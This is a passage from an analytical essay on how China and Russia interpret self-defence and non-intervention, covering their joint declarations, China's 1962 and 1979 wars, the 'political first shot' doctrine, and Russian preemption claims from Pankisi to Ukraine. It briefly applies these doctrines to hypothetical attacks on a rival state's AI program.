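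The 2025 wording changes less than it appears to, because China and Russia had already declared full support in 2016 for non-intervention in the internal and external affairs of states. But a government that secretly ruined a rival's training run without trying to topple anyone could argue that the older, specific condemnation did not apply. The 2025 wording removes that argument if the AI program counts as an internal affair.

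Brunk noticed another loophole in 2016. A state might deny that the government it was undermining was "legitimate". The 2025 text still uses the word, but it now qualifies only the example.

The 2025 clause is also broader than the test in the *Nicaragua* judgment, since China and Russia condemn "any interference" in internal affairs and do not mention coercion. They may assume that only coercive interference violates the principle. If they don't, they are also condemning some of their own conduct, including Russia's efforts to influence foreign elections.

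### The 2022 and 2026 joint statements

The two presidents' joint statements are more political than the declarations, and in them the principle of sovereign equality competes with a claim about security. When Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Beijing on February 4, 2022, they declared that no state should ensure its security "at the expense of the security of other States", a principle diplomats call indivisible security. They opposed any further enlargement of NATO and promised to resist "colour revolutions", popular uprisings that both governments blame on Western meddling. They did not mention Ukraine, but China supported Russia's proposals for binding security guarantees in Europe, and Russia invaded Ukraine twenty days later.

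Indivisible security can conflict with each state's freedom to choose its own policy. If a neighbor joins an alliance that makes Russia less secure, Moscow can complain that the neighbor has gained safety at Russia's expense, even though joining an alliance is an ordinary exercise of sovereignty. China and Russia included both ideas in their May 2026 declaration, which says that states may freely choose their foreign partners, but that others should pay attention to the "rational security concerns of all countries" and oppose the expansion of military alliances.

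The principle could be used against an AI program in much the same way. In 2022 Xi and Putin accused certain states of seeking "unilateral military advantages to the detriment of the security of others". A government alarmed by a rival's progress toward superintelligence could make the same accusation. The accusation expresses a political grievance, however, and the two presidents did not present it as a third ground for force alongside self-defense and Security Council authorization.

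When Putin visited Beijing again on May 20, 2026, he and Xi reaffirmed the 2025 declaration and again condemned military interventions that were neither in self-defense nor authorized by the Security Council. Friends of Socialist China, a website sympathetic to Beijing, published a machine translation of the Chinese text in *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*. Xi and Putin also said that states may take countermeasures when others illegally seize their assets, so they accept self-help short of force, at least for victims of sanctions.

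#### Striking first

In the May 2026 statement, the two governments condemned plans by certain nuclear-armed states and their allies to carry out "pre-emptive and preventive missile strikes" that would decapitate and disarm an enemy. They listed strategies such as "kill chain", South Korea's name for its plan to hit North Korean missiles before launch, and "counterattack capabilities", which resembles Japan's term for its new long-range missiles.

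The passage is about missiles that threaten nuclear powers. The two governments call the plans destabilizing and provocative but don't analyze whether such strikes would be legal. Their criticism is still hard to reconcile with any argument that a state may disarm a rival before the rival attacks, including arguments Russia has made on its own behalf.

#### Venezuela

US military action in Latin America gave China and Russia an occasion to apply their doctrine. In 2025 US forces began sinking boats that Washington said were carrying drugs from Venezuela. In January 2026 they attacked Venezuela, seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York for trial. China and Russia both condemned the operation.

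In the May 2026 statement, China and Russia condemned launching military strikes on other countries, killing the leaders of sovereign states, inciting regime change and forcibly putting a head of state on trial. They said these acts seriously violated the UN Charter and international law. The passage names no country. The trial of a head of state matches Maduro's case, and the killing of leaders matches the US and Israeli attack on Iran, which the two governments condemned by name elsewhere in the statement. ABC News' *Xi, Putin condemn 'treacherous' strikes, urge US to end Iran war* (2026) quotes the condemnation of that attack from the Kremlin's version of the statement, so the quotation does not depend on the machine translation.

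The link to Venezuela is an inference, though a fairly safe one. In the summary of the statement, the two governments also reject outside interference in Latin American and Caribbean countries "under any pretext". They do not rebut the American justifications one by one. They could object to Maduro's trial by citing the rule they endorsed in 2025, that a serving head of state has absolute immunity from foreign criminal courts. Washington did not recognize Maduro as Venezuela's legitimate president, so the two sides would disagree about whether the rule applied to him.

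### The charge of double standards

Critics have accused both governments of breaking the rules they endorse. In 2016 the usual examples were Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea and China's claims in the South China Sea, where it was turning reefs into artificial islands. A note by the American Society of International Law quotes an analysis that called the 2016 declaration "a defensive political document" meant to counter such criticism. Anderson (2016), in *Text of Russia-China Joint Declaration on Promotion and Principles of International Law*, thought the two governments were partly justifying their own conduct and partly criticizing the conduct of the United States and NATO.

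The 2016 and 2025 declarations mention neither place, but both suggest how the governments could reply. The governments insist that dispute settlement depends on consent and good faith, which Brunk reads as a reference to China's complaint that the Philippines went to arbitration over the South China Sea before exhausting diplomacy. The 2025 clause that leaves unregulated matters to general international law also suits China, which claims historic rights at sea that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention.

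This is not a strong defense. China had ratified the convention, which provides for compulsory arbitration. On July 12, 2016, less than three weeks after the declaration, the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line" beyond what the convention allows.

On Crimea, Russia appeals to self-determination, saying that Crimea's people chose to join Russia. It can use the 2025 formula about respecting principles "in their entirety" to set their right to choose against Ukraine's territorial integrity. But Crimeans voted in March 2014 while Russian troops controlled the peninsula. The UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, and China was among the many states that abstained.

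Beijing and Moscow also accuse their critics of hypocrisy. In both declarations they say that good faith "excludes the practice of double standards", plainly referring to Western governments. Some of their examples are fair, but an unlawful American strike does not make a Russian annexation lawful. After the 2026 summit, the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press renewed the charge against Russia. Its *Putin and Xi signed "multipolar world" declaration* argues that Russia is violating many of the new declaration's principles, which include respect for every state's territorial integrity.

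### Where Beijing and Moscow differ

China and Russia differed most clearly on February 25, 2022, the day after the invasion of Ukraine began. The Security Council voted on a draft resolution that deplored Russia's aggression and demanded that it withdraw. Eleven members voted in favor, Russia vetoed the draft, and China abstained along with India and the United Arab Emirates. China could have voted against the draft if it had accepted Russia's claim of self-defense, but by abstaining it neither endorsed nor rejected that claim.

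China has since moved closer to Russia's language. In May 2026 the two governments called for eliminating the "root causes" of the Ukraine crisis while fully observing the principles of the UN Charter. Euromaidan Press' *Beijing endorses Moscow's 'root causes' framing on Ukraine in Putin-Xi joint statement* (2026) notes that Russian officials use the phrase for grievances ranging from NATO's expansion to Ukraine's language laws, and that Beijing still calls itself neutral. The phrase is vague enough for China to agree that the war has causes without agreeing that they gave Russia a right to start it.

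The two governments give each other only partial support on territorial questions. Russia recognizes Taiwan as part of China and supports Beijing's measures to achieve "national reunification". China supports Russia's sovereignty and territorial integrity only in general terms and does not specify in the passage whether Russian territory includes the parts of Ukraine that Moscow has annexed. On the South China Sea, Russia backs negotiation between the countries directly involved and opposes outside interference, but in that passage it does not endorse China's claims.

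The partnership is therefore narrower than the friendship with "no limits" that the two presidents declared in 2022. Chinese officials later played the phrase down, and Fu Cong, then China's ambassador to the European Union, called it mere rhetoric in 2023, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026). Military cooperation has nevertheless grown. *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, a study by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, finds that the security sections of the two countries' joint documents became increasingly specific from 2023 onward.

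The two countries have no mutual defense pact, and in 2026 they again described their relationship as non-aligned. If a third country attacked China's AI program, Russia would probably condemn the attack in the language of the 2025 declaration, but it would have no treaty duty to help China fight back.

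## China's claim that it only counterattacks

Chinese leaders have described their country's wars in much the same words for more than sixty years. Mao Zedong told colleagues in October 1962, "If someone does not attack me, I won't attack him," and added that he would certainly attack anyone who did. The Chinese government gave the United Nations the same assurance when it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and repeated it in its defense white papers of 2015 and 2019. In the 2019 paper, it also wrote that the People's Republic had never started a war or conflict. HCSS's *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026), a study from a Dutch think tank, quotes an even broader official claim that China has never invaded or bullied others and never will.

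China calls its wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 "self-defensive counterattacks". Its case is roughly that India had pushed troops into Chinese territory and refused to talk unless China first gave up land, and that Vietnamese soldiers had been killing Chinese border guards and villagers for months. China says it issued warnings each time before its troops hit back, and that they withdrew after making their point. If this account is accurate, China did more or less what Article 51 allows.

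The official account is right that China warned both neighbors and withdrew. But China's case also depends on who attacked first and what the counterattacks were meant to achieve, and the account is much weaker on both points.

### The 1962 war with India

China and India had never agreed on their border. In the east, India recognized the McMahon Line, which British officials had drawn in 1914, while China claimed about 90,000 square kilometers south of it. In the west, China held Aksai Chin, a high desert that India claimed, and had built a road across it linking Xinjiang to Tibet. After clashes in 1959, China pulled its troops back 20 kilometers from what it considered the line of actual control and stopped patrolling that strip.

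In November 1961 India began its Forward Policy, under which small numbers of lightly armed troops set up posts in the disputed areas (Jensen 2012, *A Game of Chess and a Battle of Wits*). According to the official Indian history, Chinese posts had also been gradually moving forward, and India wanted to show that the remaining land was not empty. By the end of June 1962 the Indian foreign office reported that Indian forces had taken control of more than 2,000 square miles of territory claimed by China.

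The fullest account of how China responded is *China's Decision for War with India in 1962*, by the American political scientist John Garver. He drew on Chinese histories and memoirs, mostly from the 1990s. These are selective and were generally written to justify the war, so they are more persuasive where they contradict the official story.

At first Chinese troops withdrew when they met a new Indian post. Then Mao ordered them to hold their ground and build their own posts around the Indian ones, a policy he called "armed coexistence". He insisted that they not fire first without his personal approval. Under orders issued in July, soldiers were to warn approaching Indians several times, and to prepare to defend themselves only if the Indians came within 50 meters and there was no other way to survive. Meanwhile China proposed talks without preconditions, but India wanted China to leave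 Aksai Chin first.

The crisis came at Thagla Ridge, near Bhutan. On September 8 about 800 Chinese soldiers surrounded an Indian post at the foot of the ridge. Ten days later an Indian spokesman announced that the government would drive Chinese forces from the area, and clashes followed on September 20 and 24. The main events after that, in Garver's chronology, were these:

- **October 6:** Mao and the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, decided in principle on a large attack to punish India.
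- **October 9–10:** Indian troops moved to outflank the ridge and, according to a Chinese military historian, opened fire on a Chinese outpost. A Chinese battalion counterattacked, and eleven Chinese soldiers died.
- **October 12:** Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru told the press that Indian forces still had orders to "free our country" of Chinese troops.
- **October 18:** The Politburo, the party's top leadership, approved the war plan and set the attack for October 20.

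At five in the morning on October 20, massed Chinese artillery opened fire on a weak Indian garrison in the Namka Chu valley, below the ridge. According to the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, the assault let Chinese troops advance 160 miles within the month.

#### What China told the world

Four days later, the Chinese government gave a different version in *The Sino-Indian Boundary Question* (1962). It said Indian forces had started "a massive general offensive" in both the east and the west on October 20, so Chinese frontier guards "had no choice but to strike back in self-defence".

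China claimed that India had launched a general offensive on the same morning as China's own. This is inconsistent with Garver's sources, according to which China's leaders chose the date two days in advance. China would have had a better case if it had pointed to the fighting of October 10 instead.

The statement appeals to the Five Principles and to the Bandung Conference, a 1955 meeting of Asian and African states, but does not invoke Article 51. Beijing had less reason than other governments to use the Charter's procedures, since the rival government in Taiwan held China's UN seat until 1971. But because of the omission, China's first "self-defensive counterattack" provides little evidence of how Beijing read Article 51.

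#### Withdrawal and punishment

China kept to the limits it had declared. It said it did not want "a single inch of India's territory" and proposed that both armies withdraw 20 kilometers from the line of actual control. India declined and resumed attacks on November 14, and China launched a second, much larger offensive on November 18. On November 21, according to the *Minutes of Conversation between Chinese Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Hanfu and Ambassadors* (1962), Zhang told envoys from socialist countries that China would cease fire the next day and withdraw on its own initiative. When the Vietnamese ambassador remarked that some people thought China was leaving because it had lost, Zhang replied that it was quite obvious who had won.

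China promised to pull back 20 kilometers from the line of actual control as it had stood on November 7, 1959. Outlook India's *China's Seizure of Territory in Ladakh Reinforces Its Sharp Political Messages* quotes the declaration, in which China agreed to withdraw north of even the "illegal McMahon Line". India therefore recovered nearly everything it had lost in the east, while China kept Aksai Chin.

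China had motives besides generosity for withdrawing. Its military staff had planned a quick exit from the start, citing "practical difficulties" at home. Indian Defence Review adds that outside powers might have intervened on India's behalf. Still, a government seeking conquest would probably have tried to keep more territory.

The purpose of the attack is harder to defend. Chinese leaders wanted a "fierce and painful" blow, and Mao said that a victory would guarantee at least thirty years of peace with India. Aksai Chin, in the west, was the most important piece of disputed land, but China attacked mainly in the east, partly because India could rush in more troops there and so suffer a bigger defeat. That choice does not fit well with the aim of only pushing intruders out. According to a secondhand account in Fair Observer, Liu Shaoqi, then China's president, later told foreign visitors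 that China had needed to "punish" India once.

Garver finds that Chinese leaders were largely right about the border, where India was taking land that China had controlled, but badly wrong to believe that Nehru wanted to seize Tibet. India had recognized Tibet as Chinese in 1954 and had earlier helped block a Tibetan appeal to the United Nations. The American scholar Whiting (1975) also thought that China was reacting to what it saw as Indian aggression, but he judged that India's tiny additions to its border forces could hardly be seen as a strategic threat.

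Others think China had planned the war for longer. Scroll.in argues that preparations must have begun before the Forward Policy, since China had to move tens of thousands of troops and heavy equipment over very difficult terrain. This inference from logistics doesn't fit very well with Garver's finding that the order for several additional divisions to prepare to enter Tibet came only on October 8.

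China could argue that Indian troops had committed an armed attack by occupying its territory. India said the territory was Indian. Even if China was right, self-defense would most easily justify expelling the Indian posts. An offensive designed to hurt India badly enough to keep it quiet for a generation looks more like a reprisal, with a strong element of prevention.

### The 1979 war with Vietnam

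By the end of 1978 Vietnam had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, then China's main enemy, and invaded Cambodia. In January 1979 it overthrew the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian regime that China supported. Tension had also been growing on the Chinese–Vietnamese border, with shootings, territorial disputes and an exodus of ethnic Chinese from Vietnam. When China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, visited Washington at the end of January, he told President Jimmy Carter that China intended to teach Vietnam a limited lesson.

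China wrote to the United Nations twice that February. In the *Letter dated 15 February 1979 from the Permanent Representative of China* (1979), Ambassador Chen Chu told the president of the Security Council that armed Vietnamese had intruded into China more than 1,100 times in 1978, and that several hundred Chinese had been killed or wounded. He asked the UN to take the "necessary measures" to stop the incursions and to get Vietnam out of Cambodia. He did not mention Article 51 or say that China was about to attack.

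Chinese troops crossed the border two days later. This time Chen wrote expressly "in accordance with" Article 51. The *Letter dated 17 February 1979 from the Permanent Representative of China* (1979) encloses a statement from Xinhua, China's official news agency. According to Xinhua, Vietnam had carried out more than 700 armed provocations in the previous six months and had killed or wounded over 300 frontier guards and inhabitants. Xinhua said that Chinese troops, "driven beyond forbearance", had been forced to counterattack. It added that China did not want "a single inch of Vietnamese territory" and would return to guarding its own border once it had counterattacked the aggressors "as they deserve".

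The United Nations circulated these figures without checking them. Vietnam also claimed self-defense. Its foreign minister said that Chinese forces had advanced 10 kilometers into Vietnam and called the invasion a "war of aggression", according to a newspaper report from the time, *Hanoi appeals to U.N. after big offensive*.

#### Could many small attacks justify one large one?

The letter of February 17 describes no single Vietnamese attack large enough to explain a full-scale invasion. China argues instead that it could respond to the accumulation of Vietnam's actions over many months.

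This is a recognizable legal theory. Its supporters argue that a series of small attacks can together amount to an armed attack, since otherwise a state could harass its neighbor indefinitely by keeping each raid small. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice considered the alleged Iranian incidents both separately and "cumulatively" and found no armed attack either way, but it did not rule out the theory.

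But accumulation only helps China establish a right of self-defense. The invasion still had to be necessary and proportionate, and the two letters make it harder to believe that it was. China asked the UN for help and invaded 48 hours later, which left the UN little time to act. Chinese troops also captured several provincial capitals, which is not ordinarily necessary to drive out raiders.

China announced its withdrawal on March 5 and completed it by the middle of the month. It did not annex the territory it had overrun, so it kept the main promise in the letter. But it broke its promise that its troops would "strictly keep to" defending the border. Fighting there continued for much of the 1980s, and in 1984 China attacked and took disputed heights.

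Historians generally think Cambodia and Vietnam's alliance with the Soviet Union weighed heavily in Deng's decision. He wanted to show that Vietnam could not overthrow a friend of China's without being punished, and that the Soviet Union would not come to its rescue. Much of the letter of February 15 is about Cambodia, but the self-defense claim in the Article 51 letter is based on the border. Perhaps Chen saw that raids on Chinese villages were a better basis for self-defense than the fate of an allied regime. China had wider reasons for the war and could have tried to claim collective self-defense on Cambodia's behalf, but it chose the narrower argument.

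### Active defense

The military doctrine behind the slogan is active defense. Mao set it out in 1936, when the Communists were fighting a stronger Chinese government army, and also called it "offensive defense". He meant defending in order to counterattack, rather than only holding fortifications, which he thought would lead to defeat.

The idea has changed with China's circumstances. P. R. Shankar, a retired Indian general, writes in an opinion piece that under Mao it meant giving up territory to gain time and wearing an invader down with guerrilla tactics, while under Deng it meant keeping the enemy far away. The change makes sense, because a country with rich coastal cities and factories has more to lose by retreating than a poor, rural one.

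The Chinese government's 2015 white paper, *China's Military Strategy*, describes active defense as combining defense at the strategic level with offense at the operational and tactical levels. The strategic level concerns the reason for going to war, while the other two concern how the armed forces fight campaigns and battles. So a Chinese general can plan deep strikes and surprise attacks without contradicting the doctrine, as long as political leaders regard the war as a whole as defensive. In the 1962 war with India, for example, the PLA (the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) planned an offensive that China's leaders called self-defense.

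The 2019 white paper keeps this formula and the promise not to attack unless attacked. In 2026, HCSS still cites similar wording as China's published statement of its strategy. The National Defense Law, last revised in 2020, also commits China to active defense. None of these texts explains how to tell when someone has attacked China.

### The political first shot

The textbook *The Science of Military Strategy* comes closer to an answer. It is published by the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute. The Federation of American Scientists, in *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*, calls it "authoritative" and "influential", and notes that the 2013 edition was the first revision since 2001. The book is useful evidence of how Chinese officers learn to think about war, but it isn't law and doesn't bind the leaders who would order the use of force.

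In the 2001 edition, which the Academy's press published in English in 2005, editors Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi write that a policy of striking only after the enemy has struck does not require a country to wait passively for the blow. They distinguish the first shot "on the plane of politics" from the first shot on the plane of tactics. If a country or organization violates another country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, they write, the victim has "the right to 'fire the first shot' on the plane of tactics".

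The reasoning has four steps:

1. China does not strike first.
2. An enemy can strike politically as well as militarily, by violating China's sovereignty and territorial integrity.
3. Once that has happened, the enemy has already fired the first shot that matters.
4. China may then open fire before the enemy does, and its attack still counts as a response.

Suppose another country sends unarmed engineers to a reef that China claims. They raise a flag and start building a weather station. Nobody fires a shot. China protests, sets a deadline, and then declares that the landing has violated its sovereignty. When the deadline passes, Chinese missiles sink two of the other country's patrol ships.

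According to the textbook's reasoning, the engineers' government fired the first shot and China responded. Under the test in the *Nicaragua* judgment, China's missile strike would probably be the armed attack, and the other country would have the right to defend itself. Landing unarmed engineers might violate China's sovereignty, if the reef is China's, but it falls far short of the gravest form of force.

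China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are exhausted, and neither trigger need involve gunfire. Taiwan may also be why Peng and Yao wrote "country or organization". Taiwan is a special case, however, because China regards it as an internal matter and would say that it needs no right under Article 51 to act there.

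#### Does the doctrine restrain China?

The passage can be read to mean that China may use force only after a violation of its sovereignty and territory, and that a neighbor does not commit one merely by growing stronger. China's record partly supports this reading. In 1962 Mao tolerated Indian posts for months, sent repeated warnings and kept personal control over the first shot. China has not fought a major war since 1979. When Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in June 2020, at least 24 died, apparently without anyone firing a gun.

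Military writing on cyber operations has also become somewhat more cautious. The 2001 textbook urged the PLA to "gain the initiative through striking first" in information operations. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy*, the 2013 edition and a 2015 textbook from China's National Defense University put relatively more weight on defense.

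China's claim can be read permissively because Beijing would decide for itself when someone had fired a political first shot. China's territorial claims are wide, and many of its neighbors dispute them. Peng and Yao set no minimum for how serious a violation must be, and they don't require China to go to the Security Council first. The 2015 textbook emphasizes defense, but it also teaches that whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace "will win the initiative in war", which is a strong reason not to wait.

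The 1962 war supports this reading too. Mao had already decided to fight when he considered letting Indian troops advance a little further, so that the world would more readily see the war as self-defense. China's patience that year also had practical causes, and it ended once the risks had fallen. In June the United States indicated that it would not support an invasion of the mainland from Taiwan, and in mid-October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to stand with China.

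The permissive reading fits the text better, because nothing in the passage would stop a determined Chinese leader from firing first. The passage explains how China would justify doing so, but it is poor evidence of how often China would want to. China's record since 1979 suggests that it has wanted to fire first less often than the doctrine would allow.

The doctrine would apply to AI quite differently depending on where the damage occurred. If foreign agents or malware wrecked a data center in China, Beijing could call that a political first shot under a fairly close reading of the textbook. A rival that builds AI in a laboratory on its own soil violates nobody's territory, so a Chinese strike on that laboratory would need another justification, such as a claim that the rival's AI threatened China's security. Both points are inferences, since Peng and Yao were not writing about AI.

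### What China says about Article 51

At the United Nations, China has defended a much narrower right of self-defense. Its clearest statement came in 2005, two years after the American-led invasion of Iraq, during a debate over UN reform. A panel of experts, and later Secretary-General Kofi Annan, had argued that Article 51 already covers imminent attacks. China welcomed the panel's report in general, but not this argument.

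In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on the United Nations* (2005), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Article 51 should "neither be amended nor reinterpreted". It said that states may use force without Security Council authorization only in "self-defense under armed attack", and that the Council should determine whether an urgent threat exists and deal with it "with prudence". The ministry also rejected any general formula for deciding when to use force, and wanted the Council to judge each case on its facts.

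That leaves little room to justify attacking an AI program as self-defense. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would face, at most, an urgent threat, and on China's 2005 reading it would have to take the matter to the Security Council.

The paper is also hard to reconcile with the political first shot, because "armed attack" is a much higher threshold than a violation of sovereignty. The paper could be read as China's legal position and the textbook as only military theory, and an official paper does deserve more weight as evidence of what Beijing thinks the law is. But Chinese practice suggests a way to hold both positions. In 1962 and 1979, China claimed that it had already been attacked, not that it was preempting an attack. A government that is free to decide when the other side attacked has little need for a right of preemption, and can oppose one at the UN without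 giving up much.

A stricter reading of its own paper would have made China's use of force in 1979 harder to justify. The ministry does not explain whether hundreds of border incidents can add up to an armed attack, or how large the response may be. The Article 51 letter to the UN was weakest on these two points.

The paper is more than twenty years old, but Beijing does not appear to have withdrawn it. It requires an armed attack for self-defense, which makes it stricter than the 2025 declaration with Russia. A government that wanted to hold China to a narrow view of Article 51 would do better to quote the paper than the declaration.

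## Russia's claims to a right to strike first, from 2002 to Ukraine

Russian officials have talked about striking first more openly than Chinese officials, who have insisted each time that the other side had already attacked. Russian officials have said at various times that terrorists were about to attack again, that Russia could destroy terrorist bases anywhere in the world, and that a war with hostile forces in Ukraine was only a matter of time.

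This was a change from the Soviet Union's official view of when states may use force, which the Russian jurist Tuzmukhamedov, in *Preemption by Armed Force of Trans-boundary Terrorist Threats*, describes as narrow. The Soviet Union joined the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war, and a 1933 convention that defined aggression. It also invaded Finland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and Tuzmukhamedov expects critics to cite those wars as precedents for using force without having been attacked. But the official position left the Soviet Union's successors without a ready-made doctrine of striking first.

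### The Pankisi Gorge, 2002

The Pankisi Gorge is a small mountain valley in Georgia, just south of Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatists. On September 11, 2002, a year after the attacks on the United States, President Vladimir Putin accused Georgia of letting terrorists shelter there. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, had the statement circulated to the Security Council in *Letter dated 11 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation* (2002).

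Putin complained of places where governments were "unable or unwilling" to counter terrorists. The United States later used nearly the same words to justify strikes on armed groups in Syria. On this view, a state may attack such a group in another country if that country can't or won't stop it.

Putin said Russia would reserve the right to act under Article 51 if Georgia could not secure the border, kept ignoring Security Council Resolution 1373 and did not end raids into Russia. Resolution 1373, adopted after the September 11 attacks, requires states to keep terrorists from using their territory against other countries. Putin also asked the General Staff whether it could strike "reliably identified terrorist bases during pursuit operations".

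Putin's claim was fairly limited. He said that fighters had already crossed into Russia and would try again, and the strikes he described would come while Russian forces were chasing them. He accused the fighters in Georgia of preparing further crimes, but he did not say that Russia could attack Georgia because it might become dangerous one day.

Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the statement an undisguised threat of force. In his reply, which his ambassador sent to the UN as *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Georgia* (Adamia, 2002), he wrote that Article 51 did not apply because Georgia had not attacked Russia. He added that most of the armed men were Russian citizens and that Russia's own war had driven them over the border. He said international monitors had found no threat to Russia from Georgia but had recorded Russian aircraft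 attacking Georgian villages.

Shevardnadze's legal point was strong on the traditional view, which allows self-defense only against an attack by a state or by armed bands that a state has sent. The law on armed groups acting alone is less settled. In its 2005 judgment on the Congo, the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Resolution 1373 doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't authorize UN members to bomb a country that fails to comply with it.

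Russia may also have meant the threat mainly as pressure. It wanted extraditions and a joint operation, and RFE/RL (2002), a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Georgia had always refused to let Russian troops in. Shevardnadze doubted that Russia was preparing for war. He and Putin met in October, and the crisis eased.

Washington was setting out its own doctrine of preemption that same month. *Quod Licet Iovi*, a PONARS Eurasia policy memo, says Russia had "a short romance" with the American policy. A pro-government Russian news site called preemptive strikes on terrorists a matter of common sense, and the Foreign Ministry, normally a sharp critic of US policy, said only that unilateral action was not very effective.

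### The statements after Beslan

In September 2004 militants seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and nearly 350 people died. Within days General Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the General Staff, said Russia would act against terrorist bases "in any region at the earliest stage", according to RFE/RL. Defense Minister Sergei Ivanov also claimed a right to strike terrorists at home and abroad.

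The two men dropped most of Putin's limits, mentioning neither pursuit nor a government's prior refusal to help. "At the earliest stage" also suggests destroying a base before anyone there has planned a particular attack, which would be preventive rather than preemptive force.

That December, according to OODA Loop (2004), a site that summarizes security news, Ivanov said that Russia would rule out only nuclear weapons in such strikes. Citing Security Council Resolution 1566, adopted after Beslan, he said that the strikes already had a legal basis. But the resolution calls on states to cooperate in finding terrorists and bringing them to justice. It doesn't authorize attacks on terrorist bases in another country.

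A month later, in January 2005, Ivanov argued more from common sense than from law. "A war has been declared on us," he told reporters, according to Interfax's *Russia reserves right to preemptive strikes on terrorists (Part 2)*. He asked what a state was supposed to do if a country was harboring terrorists who were planning an attack. He also said that preemptive strikes were not a Russian invention, and the Irish Examiner's *Russia reiterates right to use preventative strikes* reports that he called them common American practice.

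The Foreign Ministry's version was much narrower. OODA Loop summarizes an undated statement in which the ministry called preventive strikes a last resort and gave a test for them:

1. A country has suffered a terrorist attack.
2. It has serious grounds to believe that another attack from the same "established source" is unavoidable.
3. It may then take the necessary measures to remove or reduce the remaining threat.

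In another undated answer, published by the Acronym Institute, a Russian official likewise described the right as "specific, linked to specific threats" and promised to use it only with the necessary evidence.

The ministry's rule gave any country the right to strike first, but only against terrorism and only after an earlier attack. But a second attack can be unavoidable without being imminent, so the rule sets no limit on how soon the danger must come, and it leaves the threatened state to judge the evidence.

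Russia's partners did not object strongly. Britain's foreign secretary called Russia's stance understandable, and an EU spokeswoman was not sure that Baluyevsky was stating government policy. In RFE/RL's *UN* (2004), the American law professor Ruth Wedgwood read the Russian statements as directed at terrorist groups, which she considered less provocative than a threat against states. Her distinction is useful but incomplete, because a missile fired at a terrorist camp abroad also hits the territory of a state.

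### The laws of 2006 and 2009

Russia wrote some of these powers into its 2006 law on countering terrorism, which lets the president order strikes from Russian territory on terrorists or their bases abroad. He can also send troops if the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, agrees.

A 2009 amendment to Russia's law on defense allows troops to be used abroad to repel attacks on Russian forces, protect Russian citizens from armed attack, and fight piracy. It also allows them to repel or prevent an armed attack on another state that has asked Russia for help.

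The word "prevent" allows Russia to act before anyone attacks the state that asked for help. However, the amendment also requires such operations to follow international law, and a national parliament can't give itself a right to use force in another country. These laws show what a Russian president may order under Russian law, but they are much weaker evidence of what Moscow believes Article 51 allows.

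The counterterrorism law doesn't obviously apply to a foreign government's AI program, and Russia's public military doctrines offer little guidance either. An analyst writing for Russia Matters, a Harvard-based site, says the Kremlin has left preemption out of them, though he thinks it might reconsider if NATO's forces continue to outmatch Russian defenses.

### Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014

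In Georgia, Russia claimed to be responding to an attack that had already happened. On the night of August 7, 2008, Georgian forces attacked the main town of South Ossetia, a breakaway region where Russia had peacekeepers. Russia sent in troops, who soon advanced well beyond the region.

Russia's formal legal argument was self-defense, as the Belgium-based lawyers Corten and Koutroulis (2023) show in *The 2022 Russian intervention in Ukraine*, although Russian officials also spoke of genocide and of Russian citizens in danger. Moscow treated the attacks on its peacekeepers and citizens as an armed attack on Russia, and did not claim a separate right to protect its nationals.

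Russia's claim to self-defense in Georgia in 2008 was stronger than its later claims. An EU-appointed fact-finding mission accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers if Georgian forces had attacked them, but found that much of the Russian campaign went far beyond reasonable defense. It also rejected any independent right to use force to protect nationals abroad. Russia had issued passports to many of the South Ossetians it said it was protecting, and a broad right to protect nationals would let a state create its own reason to intervene in this way.

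Russia justified its use of force in Crimea mainly by saying it had been invited. In March 2014 its UN ambassador produced a letter in which Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who had fled Kyiv, asked for Russian troops. Putin also spoke of protecting Russian citizens and Russian speakers. Russia then recognized Crimea as independent and annexed it two days after the Crimean referendum.

Nobody had attacked Russia in Crimea, so an invitation from Yanukovych was a useful justification for intervening there. But Yanukovych no longer controlled the country and parliament had voted to remove him, so his authority to invite anyone was doubtful. Even a valid invitation to restore order would not have allowed Russia to keep the peninsula.

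### The case for invading Ukraine in 2022

Putin gave his reasons for the invasion in a televised speech on February 24, 2022. Russia sent the text to the UN that day as its notice of self-defense under Article 51 (*Letter dated 24 February 2022 from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, 2022). Putin mixed three arguments into a long account of Russian grievances: that Russia was defending two new states, that it was defending itself, and that it was stopping a genocide.

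#### The defense of Donetsk and Luhansk

Russia developed the first argument most fully. Separatists whom Russia supported had held parts of Ukraine's Donetsk and Luhansk regions since 2014. Russia recognized both as independent states on February 21, 2022, and ratified treaties of mutual assistance with them the next day. Its case can be put in five steps:

1. The 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration protects the territorial integrity only of states whose government represents the whole people.
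2. Ukraine had abused the people of the Donbas, the area that includes both regions, for eight years and so had lost that protection.
3. The two regions were therefore free to become states.
4. Ukraine was attacking them, and they asked Russia for help.
5. Russia could use force on their behalf, as collective self-defense.

This argument is fairly careful in form. Unlike the United States in the *Nicaragua* case, Russia received a request for help before it acted and reported to the Security Council on the first day. The fighting in the Donbas was also real and had killed about 14,000 people since 2014, though that figure includes soldiers and fighters on both sides.

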